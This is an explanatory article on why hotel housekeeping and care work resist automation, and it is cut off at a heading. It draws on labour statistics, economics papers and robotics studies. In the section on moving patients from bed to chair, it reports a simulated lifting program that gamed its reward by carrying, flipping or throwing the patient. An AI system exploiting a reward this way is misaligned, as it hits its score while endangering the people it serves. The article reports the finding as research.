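# Why hotel housekeeping and similar low-wage service jobs are hard to automate, and how labour shortages affect the case for service robots

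## What are these jobs, and why did economists expect machines to leave them alone?

Hotel room attendants, also called housekeepers, clean guest rooms and prepare them for the next night. They strip and make beds, scrub bathrooms, replace towels and vacuum, usually under a room quota, which is the number of rooms an attendant must finish in a shift. Other low-wage service workers include janitors, office cleaners and the care workers who help old or disabled people wash, dress, eat and move about. These jobs are among the lowest paid in rich countries, and people still do almost all of the work by hand.

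From the early 2000s, economists who study automation argued that cleaning and caring would be automated later than much better-paid clerical work. Outsiders may think these jobs were simply overlooked, because a new hotel housekeeper can start after a little training, while far more elaborate work in car plants and bank back offices was automated decades ago. The economists' reasons still shape the debate about service robots, which are robots that do useful work for people or premises outside industrial production.

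### The workers and their pay

US statisticians classify room attendants as "maids and housekeeping cleaners". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* defines the job as light cleaning of homes and of establishments such as hotels and hospitals, with duties that include making beds, replenishing linens and cleaning rooms and halls. The wording in the May 2005 edition, eighteen years earlier, is nearly the same.

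The latest official count, for May 2025, comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026):

| Occupation | Jobs | Median hourly pay | Share of the all-jobs median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 860,670 | $17.07 | 70% |
| Janitors and other cleaners | 2,209,760 | $17.71 | 72% |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4,305,810 | $17.21 | 70% |
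| Nursing assistants | 1,448,910 | $20.32 | 83% |
| All occupations | 155,495,730 | $24.51 | 100% |

The four occupations account for about 8.8 million jobs, roughly one in eighteen in the United States. Home health and personal care aides are the country's largest occupation. Nursing assistants provide much the same physical care, mostly in nursing homes and hospitals, for somewhat higher pay. Cleaners' pay does not rise much with experience. According to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, part of a government-sponsored database of occupations, a maid at the ninetieth percentile earned $23.35 an hour in 2025, still less than the median American worker.

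The survey leaves out private households and the self-employed, so it misses many domestic cleaners and privately hired carers. Its total for maids combines hotel staff with people who clean hospital wards. It records only wages, but employers also pay for payroll taxes, benefits, recruitment and training. With those limits in mind, the number of maids has barely changed. The Bureau counted 893,820 in May 2005, about 4 percent more than in 2025. Its methods changed in between, but even if they had not, such a small decline would be weak evidence of mechanisation.

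Pay for these jobs looks similarly low in Britain. The Low Pay Commission, which advises the government on the minimum wage, lists cleaning, hospitality and social care among the country's low-paying sectors. Many workers in these sectors earn at or just above the minimum, which has been £12.71 an hour for adults since April 2026. The government has asked the Commission to keep the minimum at two-thirds of median hourly pay or higher, so a British cleaner earning it is paid about as much relative to the national median as an American room attendant.

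Low pay goes with low barriers to entry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* lists a high school diploma as the typical education for aides, with no previous experience and short on-the-job training. The economics of automation starts from the discovery that work people learn this quickly can still be hard for machines.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Until the early 2000s most economists sorted workers by education and assumed that new technology favoured the educated. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed analysing jobs by task instead. In their task approach, a job is a bundle of tasks, and whether a machine can do the job depends on which of those tasks it can do.

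Suppose an attendant spends thirty minutes on a room, four of them vacuuming. A robot that vacuumed flawlessly would free 13 percent of her time and leave her with 26 minutes of work. Across a staff of fifteen, the saving adds up to two jobs. Partial automation can therefore reduce the number of attendants a hotel needs, but it can't replace all of them, and it saves no labour if the attendant has to wait while the robot finishes.

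Autor, Levy and Murnane separated routine from non-routine tasks. A routine task follows a fixed sequence of steps that somebody can specify fully in advance, such as adding a column of figures or welding the same seam on identical parts. An attendant who makes a dozen or more beds a day may find the work tedious, but it is not routine in this sense, because each bed starts in a different tangle, with a guest's belongings in a different place around it. Making beds is a non-routine manual task, meaning physical work that needs continual adjustment to the place, the objects or the person.

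A short equation carries their argument:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital measured by the routine labour it can replace, N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers are a *substitute* for routine workers because R and C are added together. An employer buys whichever is cheaper, so the wage for routine work cannot stay above the price of a computer that does the same thing. N multiplies the bracket, so cheap computing raises the value of each hour of non-routine work, which makes computers a *complement* to the people who do it.

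Unlike managers and engineers, cleaners do not fit the N in this equation well, and Autor, Levy and Murnane treated them separately. Their table of examples lists janitorial services and truck driving as non-routine manual work. They expected limited scope for computers to replace such workers or make them more productive.

For evidence, they matched official ratings of each occupation's demands to employment data from 1960 to 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster moved labour out of routine tasks, both clerical and manual, and into analytic and interactive ones. This shift could account for about 60 percent of the estimated growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. These results support the theory's claims about routine work, but its prediction about janitors rested more on reasoning about what a computer could do.

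### Polanyi's and Moravec's paradoxes

Part of that reasoning goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Autor later used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the problem this creates for automation. A programmer has to write down the rules of a task, but people cannot state the rules behind much of what they do well. An experienced attendant can see at a glance whether a folded towel is clean or a guest has used it and folded it back, but she can give only a few hints about how she tells.

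In a 2014 paper on Polanyi's paradox, Autor described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify the environment until a fixed procedure works, as they do in a factory. Or they can use machine learning, in which a system learns a pattern from many examples, so nobody has to state the rule. Machine learning has since advanced a great deal, so the paradox now protects a job only where examples are scarce or where recognising the right action is a small part of carrying it out.

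Moravec's paradox concerns the difficulty of carrying out physical tasks. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining sight, balance and grip for hundreds of millions of years, so people use these abilities without noticing the computation involved. Abstract reasoning is recent and less refined, which is why people find it hard and why it turned out to be comparatively easy to reproduce in a machine.

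The evolutionary story is hard to test, and the paradox is a rule of thumb about the order in which machines acquire skills that doesn't predict when they will acquire them. Still, it fits housekeeping well. Almost any healthy adult can tuck in a sheet, so the skill earns a low wage, but the low wage doesn't show that the work is easy to automate, because tucking in a sheet requires the abilities that engineers find hardest to build.

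### Where the displaced workers went

If computers replaced people in routine work but not cleaners and carers, employment should have grown at the bottom of the pay scale as well as at the top. Autor and David Dorn tested this in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013). They define service occupations as jobs that involve assisting or caring for others, including cleaners, janitors, home health aides and food service workers. The share of US working hours in these jobs was flat or falling for three decades before 1980, then rose by 30 percent between 1980 and 2005. Among workers with no college education, it rose by more than half over the same period.

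A national trend could have many causes, so Autor and Dorn compared 722 local labour markets. They scored each occupation's routine intensity as the logarithm of its routine task content minus the logarithms of its manual and abstract content. Bookkeepers score much higher than cleaners. Places that had more routine-intensive employment in 1980 later adopted computers faster, lost more routine jobs and saw larger growth in service work among people without a college education.

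Their explanation also involves demand. Automation makes goods cheaper, but people keep buying services because a cheaper television is a poor replacement for a haircut or a clean hotel room. Workers who lose routine jobs then find work in services.

The growth of cleaning and caring jobs could mean that machines could not do them. It could also mean that automation elsewhere kept pushing workers into these jobs, so employers had much less reason to look for machines. Autor and Dorn's data cannot fully separate these two causes, and a labour shortage would remove only the second. Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt also disputed the size of the effect in *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), arguing that shifts between occupations explain little of the change in American wages. Their objection bears more on inequality than on whether machines can do housekeeping.

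### A forecast that put the same jobs at risk

In the same year Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, reached a conclusion that sits badly with all this. *The Future of Employment* (2013) is famous for its estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had pushed past the old boundary around routine work, and that three "engineering bottlenecks" now marked the limit:

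- perception and manipulation, which they measured by finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions
- creative intelligence, measured by originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence, measured by social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and assisting and caring for others

They worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict those labels from the nine measures and applied it to 702 occupations.

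Frey and Osborne rated several of these jobs close to or above 0.7, their threshold for a high probability of automation, even though housekeeping and care both seem to involve the bottlenecks. Maids and housekeeping cleaners scored 0.69, janitors 0.66, personal care aides 0.74 and home health aides 0.39. The gap between the two kinds of aide is a reason to be wary of the scores' precision, because the jobs overlap so much that the Bureau of Labor Statistics now reports them as one occupation.

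The most likely reason for the high scores is the scale used to measure dexterity. The ratings come from the O*NET database and were designed to compare human workers. On that scale, screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges into crates a medium level, and open-heart surgery a high level. A job that any adult can do gets a low rating, which the classifier treats as the absence of a bottleneck. But as Moravec pointed out, a task that is easy for any adult may be very hard for a robot. Frey and Osborne correctly identified dexterity as an obstacle to automation, but they used ratings that don't measure how difficult a task is for robots.

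Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made a broader criticism in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They returned to analysing tasks, using what individual workers reported doing, and the estimated share of US jobs at high risk of automation fell from 47 percent to 9 percent.

Frey and Osborne said they were estimating technical potential, not predicting how many jobs would be lost, so headcounts cannot strictly refute them, though the direction of employment is still informative. The Bureau expects employment of home health and personal care aides to grow by 17 percent, or 739,800 jobs, between 2024 and 2034. Other such estimates have also aged poorly. In a 2026 paper on AI software, the AI company Anthropic noted that a prominent study of offshoring had identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but that most of those jobs had kept growing healthily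 a decade later.

### Exposure to software and to robots

Most newer studies avoid probabilities and measure *exposure*, the overlap between what a technology does and what a job involves. Studies of AI software consistently find that manual work is less exposed. In August 2026 the Bureau introduced four official exposure categories, from low to very high, based on five outside measures. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* that a low rating means a job's tasks do not closely match what current AI systems can do. Software may still take over the paperwork and planning around hands-on work.

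Cleaning jobs are more exposed than the average occupation to robots, but less exposed to language software. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) compiled a list of 16 robot capabilities from 78 documents. They had a language model rate how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities, then weighted the ratings by how much each occupation relies on each ability. Zero on their scale is the average occupation, and one unit is a standard deviation. Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance, the job family that includes maids, janitors and groundskeepers, scores 0.69 for robots and −1.12 for language software. Across 22 job families, the two rankings are nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.93.

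Healthcare support scores about zero for robots and −0.36 for software, but these scores probably leave out the workers who matter here: aides, nursing assistants and orderlies. The scores cover 2.1 million people, while the Bureau counts 7.9 million in the occupational family, and the difference matches the number of workers in those jobs. Sartor and colleagues dropped occupations whose official codes had changed between the two indices, so the scores almost certainly describe dental assistants, medical assistants and similar workers.

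A high score also does not mean that a robot can do the job. Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound because it does not account for whether current machines work, what they cost or whether regulators would allow them. Sewing machine operators, hand sewers and textile pressers are among the most exposed occupations, although cloth is notoriously hard for robots to handle.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) scores tasks against what robots can do today. It finds that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US economy, though mostly in limited settings, and are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed. Nursing is not, because robots can do little of the work even in highly controlled environments. Autor, Levy and Murnane classed both truck driving and janitorial work as non-routine manual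 work in 2003, but driving has since become much more exposed to automation. Non-routine manual jobs therefore differ in how hard they are to automate, and a cleaner's or carer's prospects depend on the particular skills involved.

Exposure scores are a poor guide to those details. Sartor and colleagues note that their index treats capabilities as separable and cannot represent a task that requires several at once. Changing a bed in an occupied guest room is one such task, because the attendant has to recognise what belongs to the guest, move around the furniture and control a large piece of cloth in the same few minutes.

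## What makes a hotel room harder for a robot than a factory line?

### A check-out room, step by step

Room attendants have to remove every trace of the last guest from a check-out room, which the guest has left for good, before the next guest arrives. A stay-over room, where the guest is coming back that night, needs less cleaning, but the guest's belongings are still lying about.

Few researchers have measured this work closely. For *Hotel Room Cleaning* (2021), Aguilar-Escobar, Garrido-Vega and colleagues used a stopwatch to time all eight housekeepers at a four-star hotel in Seville. They observed 74 cleanings, about half of them check-outs. The table lists the tasks in a typical working order and adds some steps that they did not time separately.

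| Step | What the attendant does | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | Knocks, opens up, looks for anything the guest left behind | not timed |
| Strip the bed | Pulls off the sheets, gathers the linen, carries the dirty linen out | 2.6 |
| Clear rubbish | Empties bins, removes used items from the bathroom | 0.7 (bathroom items only) |
| Make the bed | Fits clean sheets, covers and pillowcases, tucks and smooths them | 4.1 |
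| Scrub | Soaps and rinses the toilet, bidet and bath | 1.7 |
| Wipe the bathroom | Cleans the washbasin, mirror and shower screen, scrubs the floor | 4.1 |
| Wipe the furniture | Cleans bedside tables and other tables | 2.5 |
| Restock | Replaces towels, soap and other supplies | 1.4 |
| Vacuum | Cleans the bedroom floor | 1.6 |
| Inspect | Looks over the room for anything missed | not timed |

These averages combine check-out and stay-over rooms. Cleaning took about 20 minutes in total for a check-out, 15 for a stay-over and nearly 27 for a check-out in a suite. Making the bed is the longest single task, but the bathroom tasks together take more than a third of the time. Vacuuming, which some hotels already leave to robots, takes less than a tenth.

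A full-time housekeeper in Seville had a quota of 19 rooms in an eight-hour day. Cleaning them at the average pace takes about five hours and forty minutes, and the rest of the day is for loading the trolley, cleaning corridors and lounges, and breaks. Other hotels allow more time. In earlier studies collected by Aguilar-Escobar and colleagues, daily quotas ranged from 12 rooms at two luxury hotels in an American city to 20 at a group of Danish hotels, and cleaning a room after check-out took 42 minutes or more at one Israeli hotel. An attendant at the Flamingo in Las Vegas told the Associated Press (Yamat, 2023) that she had 13 check-outs a day at 30 to 45 minutes each, or six and a half to nearly ten hours of cleaning. She said that she and her colleagues worked through their lunch breaks to finish.

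The time attendants spend on each room depends partly on how many rooms they are assigned. In Seville, each extra room on an attendant's list was associated with about 33 seconds less spent on each room. A robot would have to match a pace that people reach by hurrying.

### The welding cell

A robot on a car line works under much more controlled conditions than it would in a hotel room. Engineers bolt the arm to the floor, and clamps hold each body panel in almost exactly the same place, so the arm can replay a stored path. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. In pharmaceutical plants, pick-and-place robots move vials between fixed positions. Fences keep people away from the arm, and when a part is missing or bent, a sensor can stop the line until a worker clears the fault.

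Some newer robots cope with more variety, but they still rely on this kind of preparation. Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan picks up items as different as books and bags of sweets. It is a fixed arm in an area without people, and it calls for human help with the few items it can't handle. Epoch AI estimates from interviews with roboticists that warehouse robots like this are over 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent.

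On a factory line the work can be brought to the robot, but a housekeeping robot has to travel to each room. Ayonga Hereid, a roboticist at Ohio State University, explains in Ohio State News' *Why household robot servants are so hard to build* that robot arms need a stable platform to work accurately, and that their accuracy drops considerably on a base that moves around. *BEHAVIOR ROBOT SUITE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a wheeled robot with two arms and a bending torso has a ten-degree error in its knee joint, its hands can end up 14 centimetres from where they should be.

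Hotels have plenty of repetitive work that a machine could take over. Aguilar-Escobar and colleagues estimated that people spent about 2.6 billion hours cleaning hotel rooms worldwide in 2015, against 1.8 billion assembling motor vehicles. This rough estimate assumes half an hour for every room and 20 hours for every vehicle. Vehicle manufacturers also work in large plants, where they can spread the cost of one robot cell over many identical parts. Even so, the comparison suggests the amount of work was never the main obstacle. A robotics professor interviewed in Globetrender's *What's your humanoid hospitality strategy?* attributes the field's past successes to controlled environments, like the factories Autor described, whereas guest rooms are designed for people to sleep in.

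### Sheets, duvets and towels

Hotel executives have long told reporters that a robot can't clean a hotel room. Once some hotels had robot vacuums, the claim became something like "a robot can't change sheets", according to *A robot can't clean a hotel room* (Wroten, 2025). Sheets are hard for robots to handle because, like towels and bin bags, they are deformable objects, which means their shape changes as someone handles them.

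A robot needs only six numbers to locate a rigid object such as a kettle, three for its position and three for its orientation. If it also knows the kettle's shape, it can work out where the handle is. A sheet can't be described so briefly, because every part of it can move separately. Even a crude model that treats a sheet as a grid of 20 by 20 points needs 1,200 numbers, and a camera can't see the points hidden inside the folds. The robot then has to predict how all the points will move when it pulls on one.

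In *Deep Transfer Learning of Pick Points on Fabric for Robot Bed-Making*, Seita, Jamali and colleagues (2018) simplified bed-making so that a one-armed robot could attempt it. They used a quarter-scale bed, 91 centimetres long, with a single blanket. They fixed one end of the blanket to the frame, as if it were already tucked in, and tossed the rest onto the bed. If the nearest corner landed out of sight or out of reach, they tossed the blanket again.

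The robot began by taking a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour. It used a neural network trained on about 2,000 such images to choose a point to grasp, and pulled that point towards the nearest uncovered corner of the bed. It then checked the result and could try up to four times on each side. On average, the blanket covered 92 percent of the bed, compared with 83 percent when the robot simply grasped the highest point and 95 percent when a person chose the points.

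These were good results for the research problem, but a guest would call a bed unmade if 8 percent of its surface were uncovered. The experiment also left out most of what an attendant does in her four minutes, such as lifting the mattress to tuck in a sheet and working a duvet into its cover. Even finding the corner of a crumpled blanket was hard. A standard corner-finding program that Seita and colleagues tried found no corner in a tenth of their images, and its average error in the others was about six times the network's.

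Towels are smaller but present the same problem. The robot maker Figure explains in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* that a towel has no fixed shape to memorise and no single correct place to grasp it, and that a slight slip of a finger can make the cloth bunch up or fall. Its robot also sometimes picked up several towels at once and had to put the extras back. Figure gives no success rate, but its account of the difficulty agrees with the academic work.

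Size makes bed linen even harder to handle. Klaas Koerten, a researcher at Hotelschool The Hague, points out in Hospitality Net's *When will humanoid robots start cleaning my hotel room?* that a king-size duvet can be 2.5 metres wide, more than any humanoid robot's arm span. Attendants can't reach across it either, so they shake the duvet out so that air carries the far edge across the bed, or set one corner and walk round to pull the other without dragging the first out of place. A robot could in principle do the same, but shaking requires it to control fast-moving cloth, and walking round the bed adds more steps at which the duvet can slip.

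Robotic bed-making has advanced since 2018. In September 2026 Figure showed a humanoid tidying, folding laundry and making beds in 30 homes it had not seen before, with an overall success rate of 56 percent, according to La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie's *Figure dévoile Helix 2.5, une IA "zero-shot" capable de faire le ménage* (2026). Finishing touches also involve deformable materials. Many hotels fold the loose end of the toilet paper into a point, and *It is worth 10 million working hours a year* reports that this took its three investigators about six seconds. A robot would have to grip and crease the thin sheet without tearing it.

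### Scrubbing, reaching and changing tools

Many factory robots only need to put a tool in the right place. A robot that scrubs a bath also has to press hard enough to remove dried soap, but not so hard that it scratches the surface or pushes itself backwards. Hereid describes physical contact as difficult to model and even harder to control.

A short calculation shows why. If the arm and its scrubbing pad behave like a spring, the force on the surface is

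F = k × x

where k is the stiffness of the arm and pad, and x is how far the robot tries to move the pad beyond the point of contact. Take a stiff arm with k = 10,000 newtons per metre. If the robot misjudges the position of the wall by one millimetre, the force changes by 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. A misjudgement of one centimetre changes it by 100 newtons. With a pad ten times softer, the same mistakes change the force by 1 and 10 newtons.

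Engineers build some give, called compliance, into robots that touch things. *SCCRUB* (2025) presents a compliant robot that cleans surfaces with bristles. Robots can also measure the force they apply and adjust it as they work. Both methods help, but a softer arm is harder to place precisely, and a bathroom has many edges, taps and corners where precision matters.

Bathrooms are also hard for a robot to see. Becher notes in *Why Don't We Have Robot Maids Yet?* that shiny, reflective objects easily cause errors in the sensors robots use to judge distance. A hotel bathroom has a mirror, a glass screen, chrome taps and wet tiles. The underside of the toilet rim and the floor behind the bowl are out of sight from most positions, and the robot's own arm often blocks its camera just as the brush reaches the dirt. An attendant can feel a gritty patch through her cloth without looking.

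A housekeeper also has to reach a lot of surface in a small space. In *Comparisons of Trunk Motions and Low Back Injury Risk*, Allread and Vossenas (2022) had twelve experienced hotel cleaners wipe down the bath, shower walls and floor of a standard guest bathroom, an estimated 12 square metres. With a hand-held rag, the cleaners bent forward by 14 to 27 degrees on average, depending on the surface. With a long-handled tool, they worked nearly upright. A robot could also use a long handle, but a longer handle magnifies small errors at the wrist.

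A wide base keeps a robot stable when it reaches out, but it may not fit between the toilet and the bath. Reach also depends on how the robot moves its body. When Jiang and colleagues tested a toilet-cleaning robot, its gripper was too far away to close the toilet cover on one attempt, so it tilted its torso forward and tried again. With a rival control method, the robot failed to close the cover in every trial because it always rolled its base backwards without moving its torso or arm to compensate.

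An attendant may also use many tools in one room, including a toilet brush, several cloths, spray bottles, a duster and a vacuum cleaner, and she must not wipe a drinking glass with the cloth that cleaned the toilet. A factory robot can keep one tool bolted to its wrist for years, but a hotel robot needs either a rack of attachments and time to change them, or hands good enough to use tools made for people. *ω-0* (2026) tests a humanoid on sweeping crumpled paper off a bed, and the robot earns one of four points for picking up the brush and dustpan and keeping control of both.

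### Rubbish, belongings and stray hairs

In that test, the researchers decided beforehand that the paper was rubbish, whereas an attendant has to decide for herself. A crumpled sheet on the desk may be a receipt the guest has finished with, or it may have a phone number on it that the guest needs.

Researchers usually supply the knowledge a robot lacks. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, gives the robot a stored "household memory" that specifies where each belonging goes and how to sort the waste. A family could build up such a record over months, but a hotel guest may stay for one night, and nobody has recorded which papers on the desk matter to her.

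Recognising objects has become much easier. Epoch AI expects general-purpose language and vision models to play a growing role in deciding where objects belong, and such a model can distinguish a sweet wrapper from a passport. The harder cases are those where the image doesn't show what should be done with an object. A hotel can handle these by having the robot set doubtful items aside. Suppose that throwing away something important costs the hotel $100 in compensation and goodwill, and that having a person check an item costs 50 cents. The robot should then bin an item only if the chance that it matters is below 0.5 percent. These cases do not rule out automation, but a person still has to check each doubtful item.

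Check-out rooms are easier in this respect, because anything left behind is either rubbish or lost property. But they take longer to clean, so a hotel that wants to give robots the simplest rooms has to choose between rooms that need less cleaning and rooms that require fewer decisions.

The final inspection requires a different kind of judgement. One hair on a pillow can spoil a guest's opinion of an otherwise clean room. A good camera can detect a dark hair on white cotton, but a grey hair on pale tiles may be visible only from certain angles, and if the robot misses it, nothing triggers a second pass.

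### Thirty steps in a row

Suppose a robot could do each part of the job quite well. It would still have to do all of them in the same room, one after another. If a clean consists of n steps, each succeeding with probability p regardless of the others, the chance of finishing the room without an error is

P = pⁿ

Thirty steps per room is a modest estimate. Aguilar-Escobar and colleagues mention a hotel that uses a list of 20, but a robot's engineers would have to divide a step like "make the bed" into many smaller actions. With 30 steps, a robot that gets each one right 99 percent of the time would clean 74 percent of its rooms without an error. On a quota of 19 rooms per shift, about five would have errors. At 99.9 percent per step, 97 percent of rooms would be free of errors, which leaves about one faulty room every two shifts. These two per-step success rates match the range that Epoch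 AI gives for warehouse robots, which work in far easier conditions.

Tests on real robots show the same effect over shorter chains. Jiang and colleagues divided five household activities into stages. Whenever the robot failed a stage, they reset the scene so that it could begin the next one from a proper starting position. Without such help, the robot completed a whole activity 58 percent of the time on average. A person operating the robot by hand needed between one and three and a half minutes for each activity, while an attendant needs about 20 minutes to clean a check-out room.

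The formula treats every error as final, which is too pessimistic. People often make small mistakes while cleaning and fix most of them within seconds. Robots can also correct their mistakes. In *Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART* (2017), the robot checks whether the corner of the sheet has reached the end of the bed frame. If it has, the robot moves to the other side. If not, it grasps and pulls again.

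Recovery changes the sum. Let d be the chance that the robot notices an error and r the chance that its second try succeeds. Each step then succeeds with probability

p′ = p + (1 − p) × d × r

The table gives the share of 30-step rooms finished without a remaining error when nine out of ten second tries succeed (r = 0.9).

| First-try success per step | No recovery | Robot notices half its errors | Robot notices nine in ten |
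|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 43% | 75% |
| 99% | 74% | 85% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

A robot that gets 95 percent of steps right but detects and corrects most of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99 percent right and never checks. Teaching a robot to detect its errors may therefore help as much as making its hands more precise.

Errors are harder to correct in a real room than in this table. Some are hard to notice, like the hair on the tiles, and others can't be undone, like a note that has gone into the rubbish chute. Errors also tend to occur together. If a sheet has caught under a bed leg, a second pull will probably fail for the same reason, and a badly fitted sheet makes the duvet harder to lay flat. On the other hand, a slightly crooked pillow matters little, so a hotel could accept some rooms that count as failures in the formula.

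The robot can also call a person for help, as Amazon's Vulcan does. At 30 steps per room and 19 rooms per shift, a robot would perform 570 steps. If it completed 99 percent of them correctly and asked for help after every error, it would call about six times a shift. Whether that saves labour depends on how long each call takes, including the attendant's trip to the room, which may be three floors away.

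Retries also take time, and Epoch AI finds that robots already typically take three to ten times as long as people. This matters less in a home, where the owner can go out and leave the robot to work. Seita and colleagues chose bed-making partly because it tolerates errors and is not urgent, but in a hotel it is urgent and errors are not tolerated. If there are four hours between check-out and check-in, an attendant who takes 20 minutes a room can finish 12 rooms. A robot that takes three times as long can finish four, and one that takes ten times as long can finish only one.

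### How much do standard rooms help?

Chain hotel rooms are usually less disorderly than family homes, and the same bed, desk and bathroom may appear a hundred times in one building. Syncere AI (2025), a start-up developing a robot for hotels, argues for starting there because hotels offer many similar rooms in which to gather data. It also argues that guests expect housekeeping to happen while they are out, so the robot doesn't have to work around people or film them.

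Hotels are standardised in several ways that help robots. A robot can store a map of each room type, showing where the toilet, sockets and bed legs are. The hotel buys one kind of towel and a few sizes of sheet, and its soap and cups come in standard shapes. Robots can use lifts instead of stairs. A supplier quoted in INCLEAN's *The rise of humanoids (and partial humanoids) in cleaning* says that without stairs, a robot on wheels can do most everyday hospitality tasks, which avoids the difficulty of walking. Developers can also train robots for one setting. In October 2026 a Singapore company, YYForce, announced that it would record the movements of housekeeping staff at a Novotel in the city to train humanoid robots, according to La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie's *Robots humanoïdes au Novotel Singapore on Stevens* (2026).

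Standard linen helps a robot only a little. Seita and colleagues tried their bed-making robot on two blankets with colours and patterns it had not trained on, and coverage stayed at 93 percent. The robot had more difficulty with how the cloth happened to be lying, which standard linen does not change.

Guests also make the work differ between identical rooms. The head of occupational health at a hotel company in the Balearic Islands, interviewed for *Perceived Factors of Stress and Its Outcomes among Hotel Housekeepers*, said, "In the same hotel, two identical rooms, the workload is different." One family comes back from the beach with sand and toys, while the family next door has spent the day somewhere else. Hospemag's *New study calculates cost of post-pandemic housekeeping* reports estimates from Optii, a seller of hotel software, for cleaning under pandemic rules in 2020. A room with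 children took 45.2 minutes, 42 percent longer than the 31.8 minutes for a business traveller's room.

In the Seville stopwatch data, room type, cleaning type and the attendant's quota together explained 41 percent of the variation in cleaning times. The other 59 percent came from things the study did not capture, probably including the state of the room, differences between workers and chance. Aguilar-Escobar and colleagues also recorded irregular jobs separately, such as mopping up spills or picking up a guest's clothes. These added only about 40 seconds to the average room, but they raised the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times vary, from 5.0 to 6.7 minutes. Most rooms needed little or no extra work but a few needed a lot, so a robot that handled every ordinary room could still need someone on call for the rest.

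Hotels have also made check-out rooms less predictable by cleaning less often during a stay. A housekeeper at the Washington Hilton told Fortune (2023) that when two or three guests share a room and nobody cleans it until they leave, the job takes more time and more cleaning products.

Hotels also differ from one another. A robot maker has to sell to many hotels to recover its development costs, and some may have deeper baths, heavier mattresses or a different way of folding towels. Roboticists use the term *transfer* for the ability to do a learned task in new places and with new objects. Epoch AI regards the lack of transfer as the main bottleneck for robots, and warns against assuming that a robot has this ability unless someone has tested the robot in new surroundings. A robot trained in one hotel's rooms may therefore need new training to work in another's.

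## Why is personal care harder still?

Care workers face most of the difficulties that room attendants do. They handle cloth, scrub, reach into cramped bathrooms and tidy other people's belongings. But they also work on and around a person, who may be frail, in pain, confused or unwilling. A robot that drops a duvet can pick it up and try again, but a mistake in handling a person can cause an injury, such as a broken hip, that a second try can't undo.

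People who doubt that robots will take over personal care may mean that machines cannot do it, that nobody wants them to, or that it would be wrong. Each claim needs different evidence. Machines could become skilful enough and people could still not want their help, while a disabled person may welcome help from a robot that others find objectionable.

### From bed to chair

A carer who moves a man from his bed to a wheelchair must first find out how much he can do for himself that morning. She rolls him on to his side, sits him up and waits in case he feels faint. When he stands, she feels through her arms how much weight his legs are taking, and if a knee gives way she pulls him against her body or lowers him back on to the bed. A machine can drop him if it reacts too late, bruise him if it grips too hard, or injure the joint if it pulls on a shoulder weakened by a stroke.

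Lifting is hard on carers too. Japanese care workers lift people about 40 times a day on average, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026). RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, built a lifting robot called RIBA around 2008, with a rounded bear's face to make patients less wary of it. Its successor, RIBA-II, won a Guinness World Record in 2011 as the first robot prototype able to lift a patient from a bed or wheelchair. Robear, a lighter model, followed in 2015. All three were research machines, and none went into regular use in care homes.

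RIBA and other Japanese robots of that period also needed a carer beside them. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robots followed a path engineers had set in advance, while the carer did tasks such as lifting the person's legs and adjusting for their height.

Miller and colleagues tried to have a robot move a patient without a carer's help. Their robot, AIREC, is a wheeled humanoid developed at Waseda University in Tokyo. They trained its control program in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. AIREC then lifted a medical mannequin from a bed, carried it to a wheelchair and set it down without human intervention. The researchers believe no humanoid had done this before.

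The mannequin weighed 15 kilograms, about as much as a small child. AIREC replayed a movement from the simulation without correcting itself along the way, and the same movement sometimes failed. A real adult would also be too heavy. Holding a 50-kilogram person half a metre from the shoulder, along with the robot's own 25-kilogram arm, takes a torque of roughly

(50 + 25) kg × 10 m/s² × 0.5 m = 375 newton-metres

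AIREC's shoulder motors can supply 220. This calculation puts the person's whole weight on one shoulder, but even if two arms shared it equally, each shoulder would need about 250. Stronger motors exist, so more money can probably solve this engineering problem.

A good lift is harder to specify. Miller and colleagues also trained a simpler program, which they rewarded mainly for bringing the simulated person closer to the wheelchair. On the longer of two routes, only one of five training runs succeeded. In the others, the program learned to carry the person upside-down by the ankles, flip them over or throw them through the air. The researchers got much better results when they also rewarded the robot for keeping its arms close to the body and gave it a rough path to follow.

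### Washing

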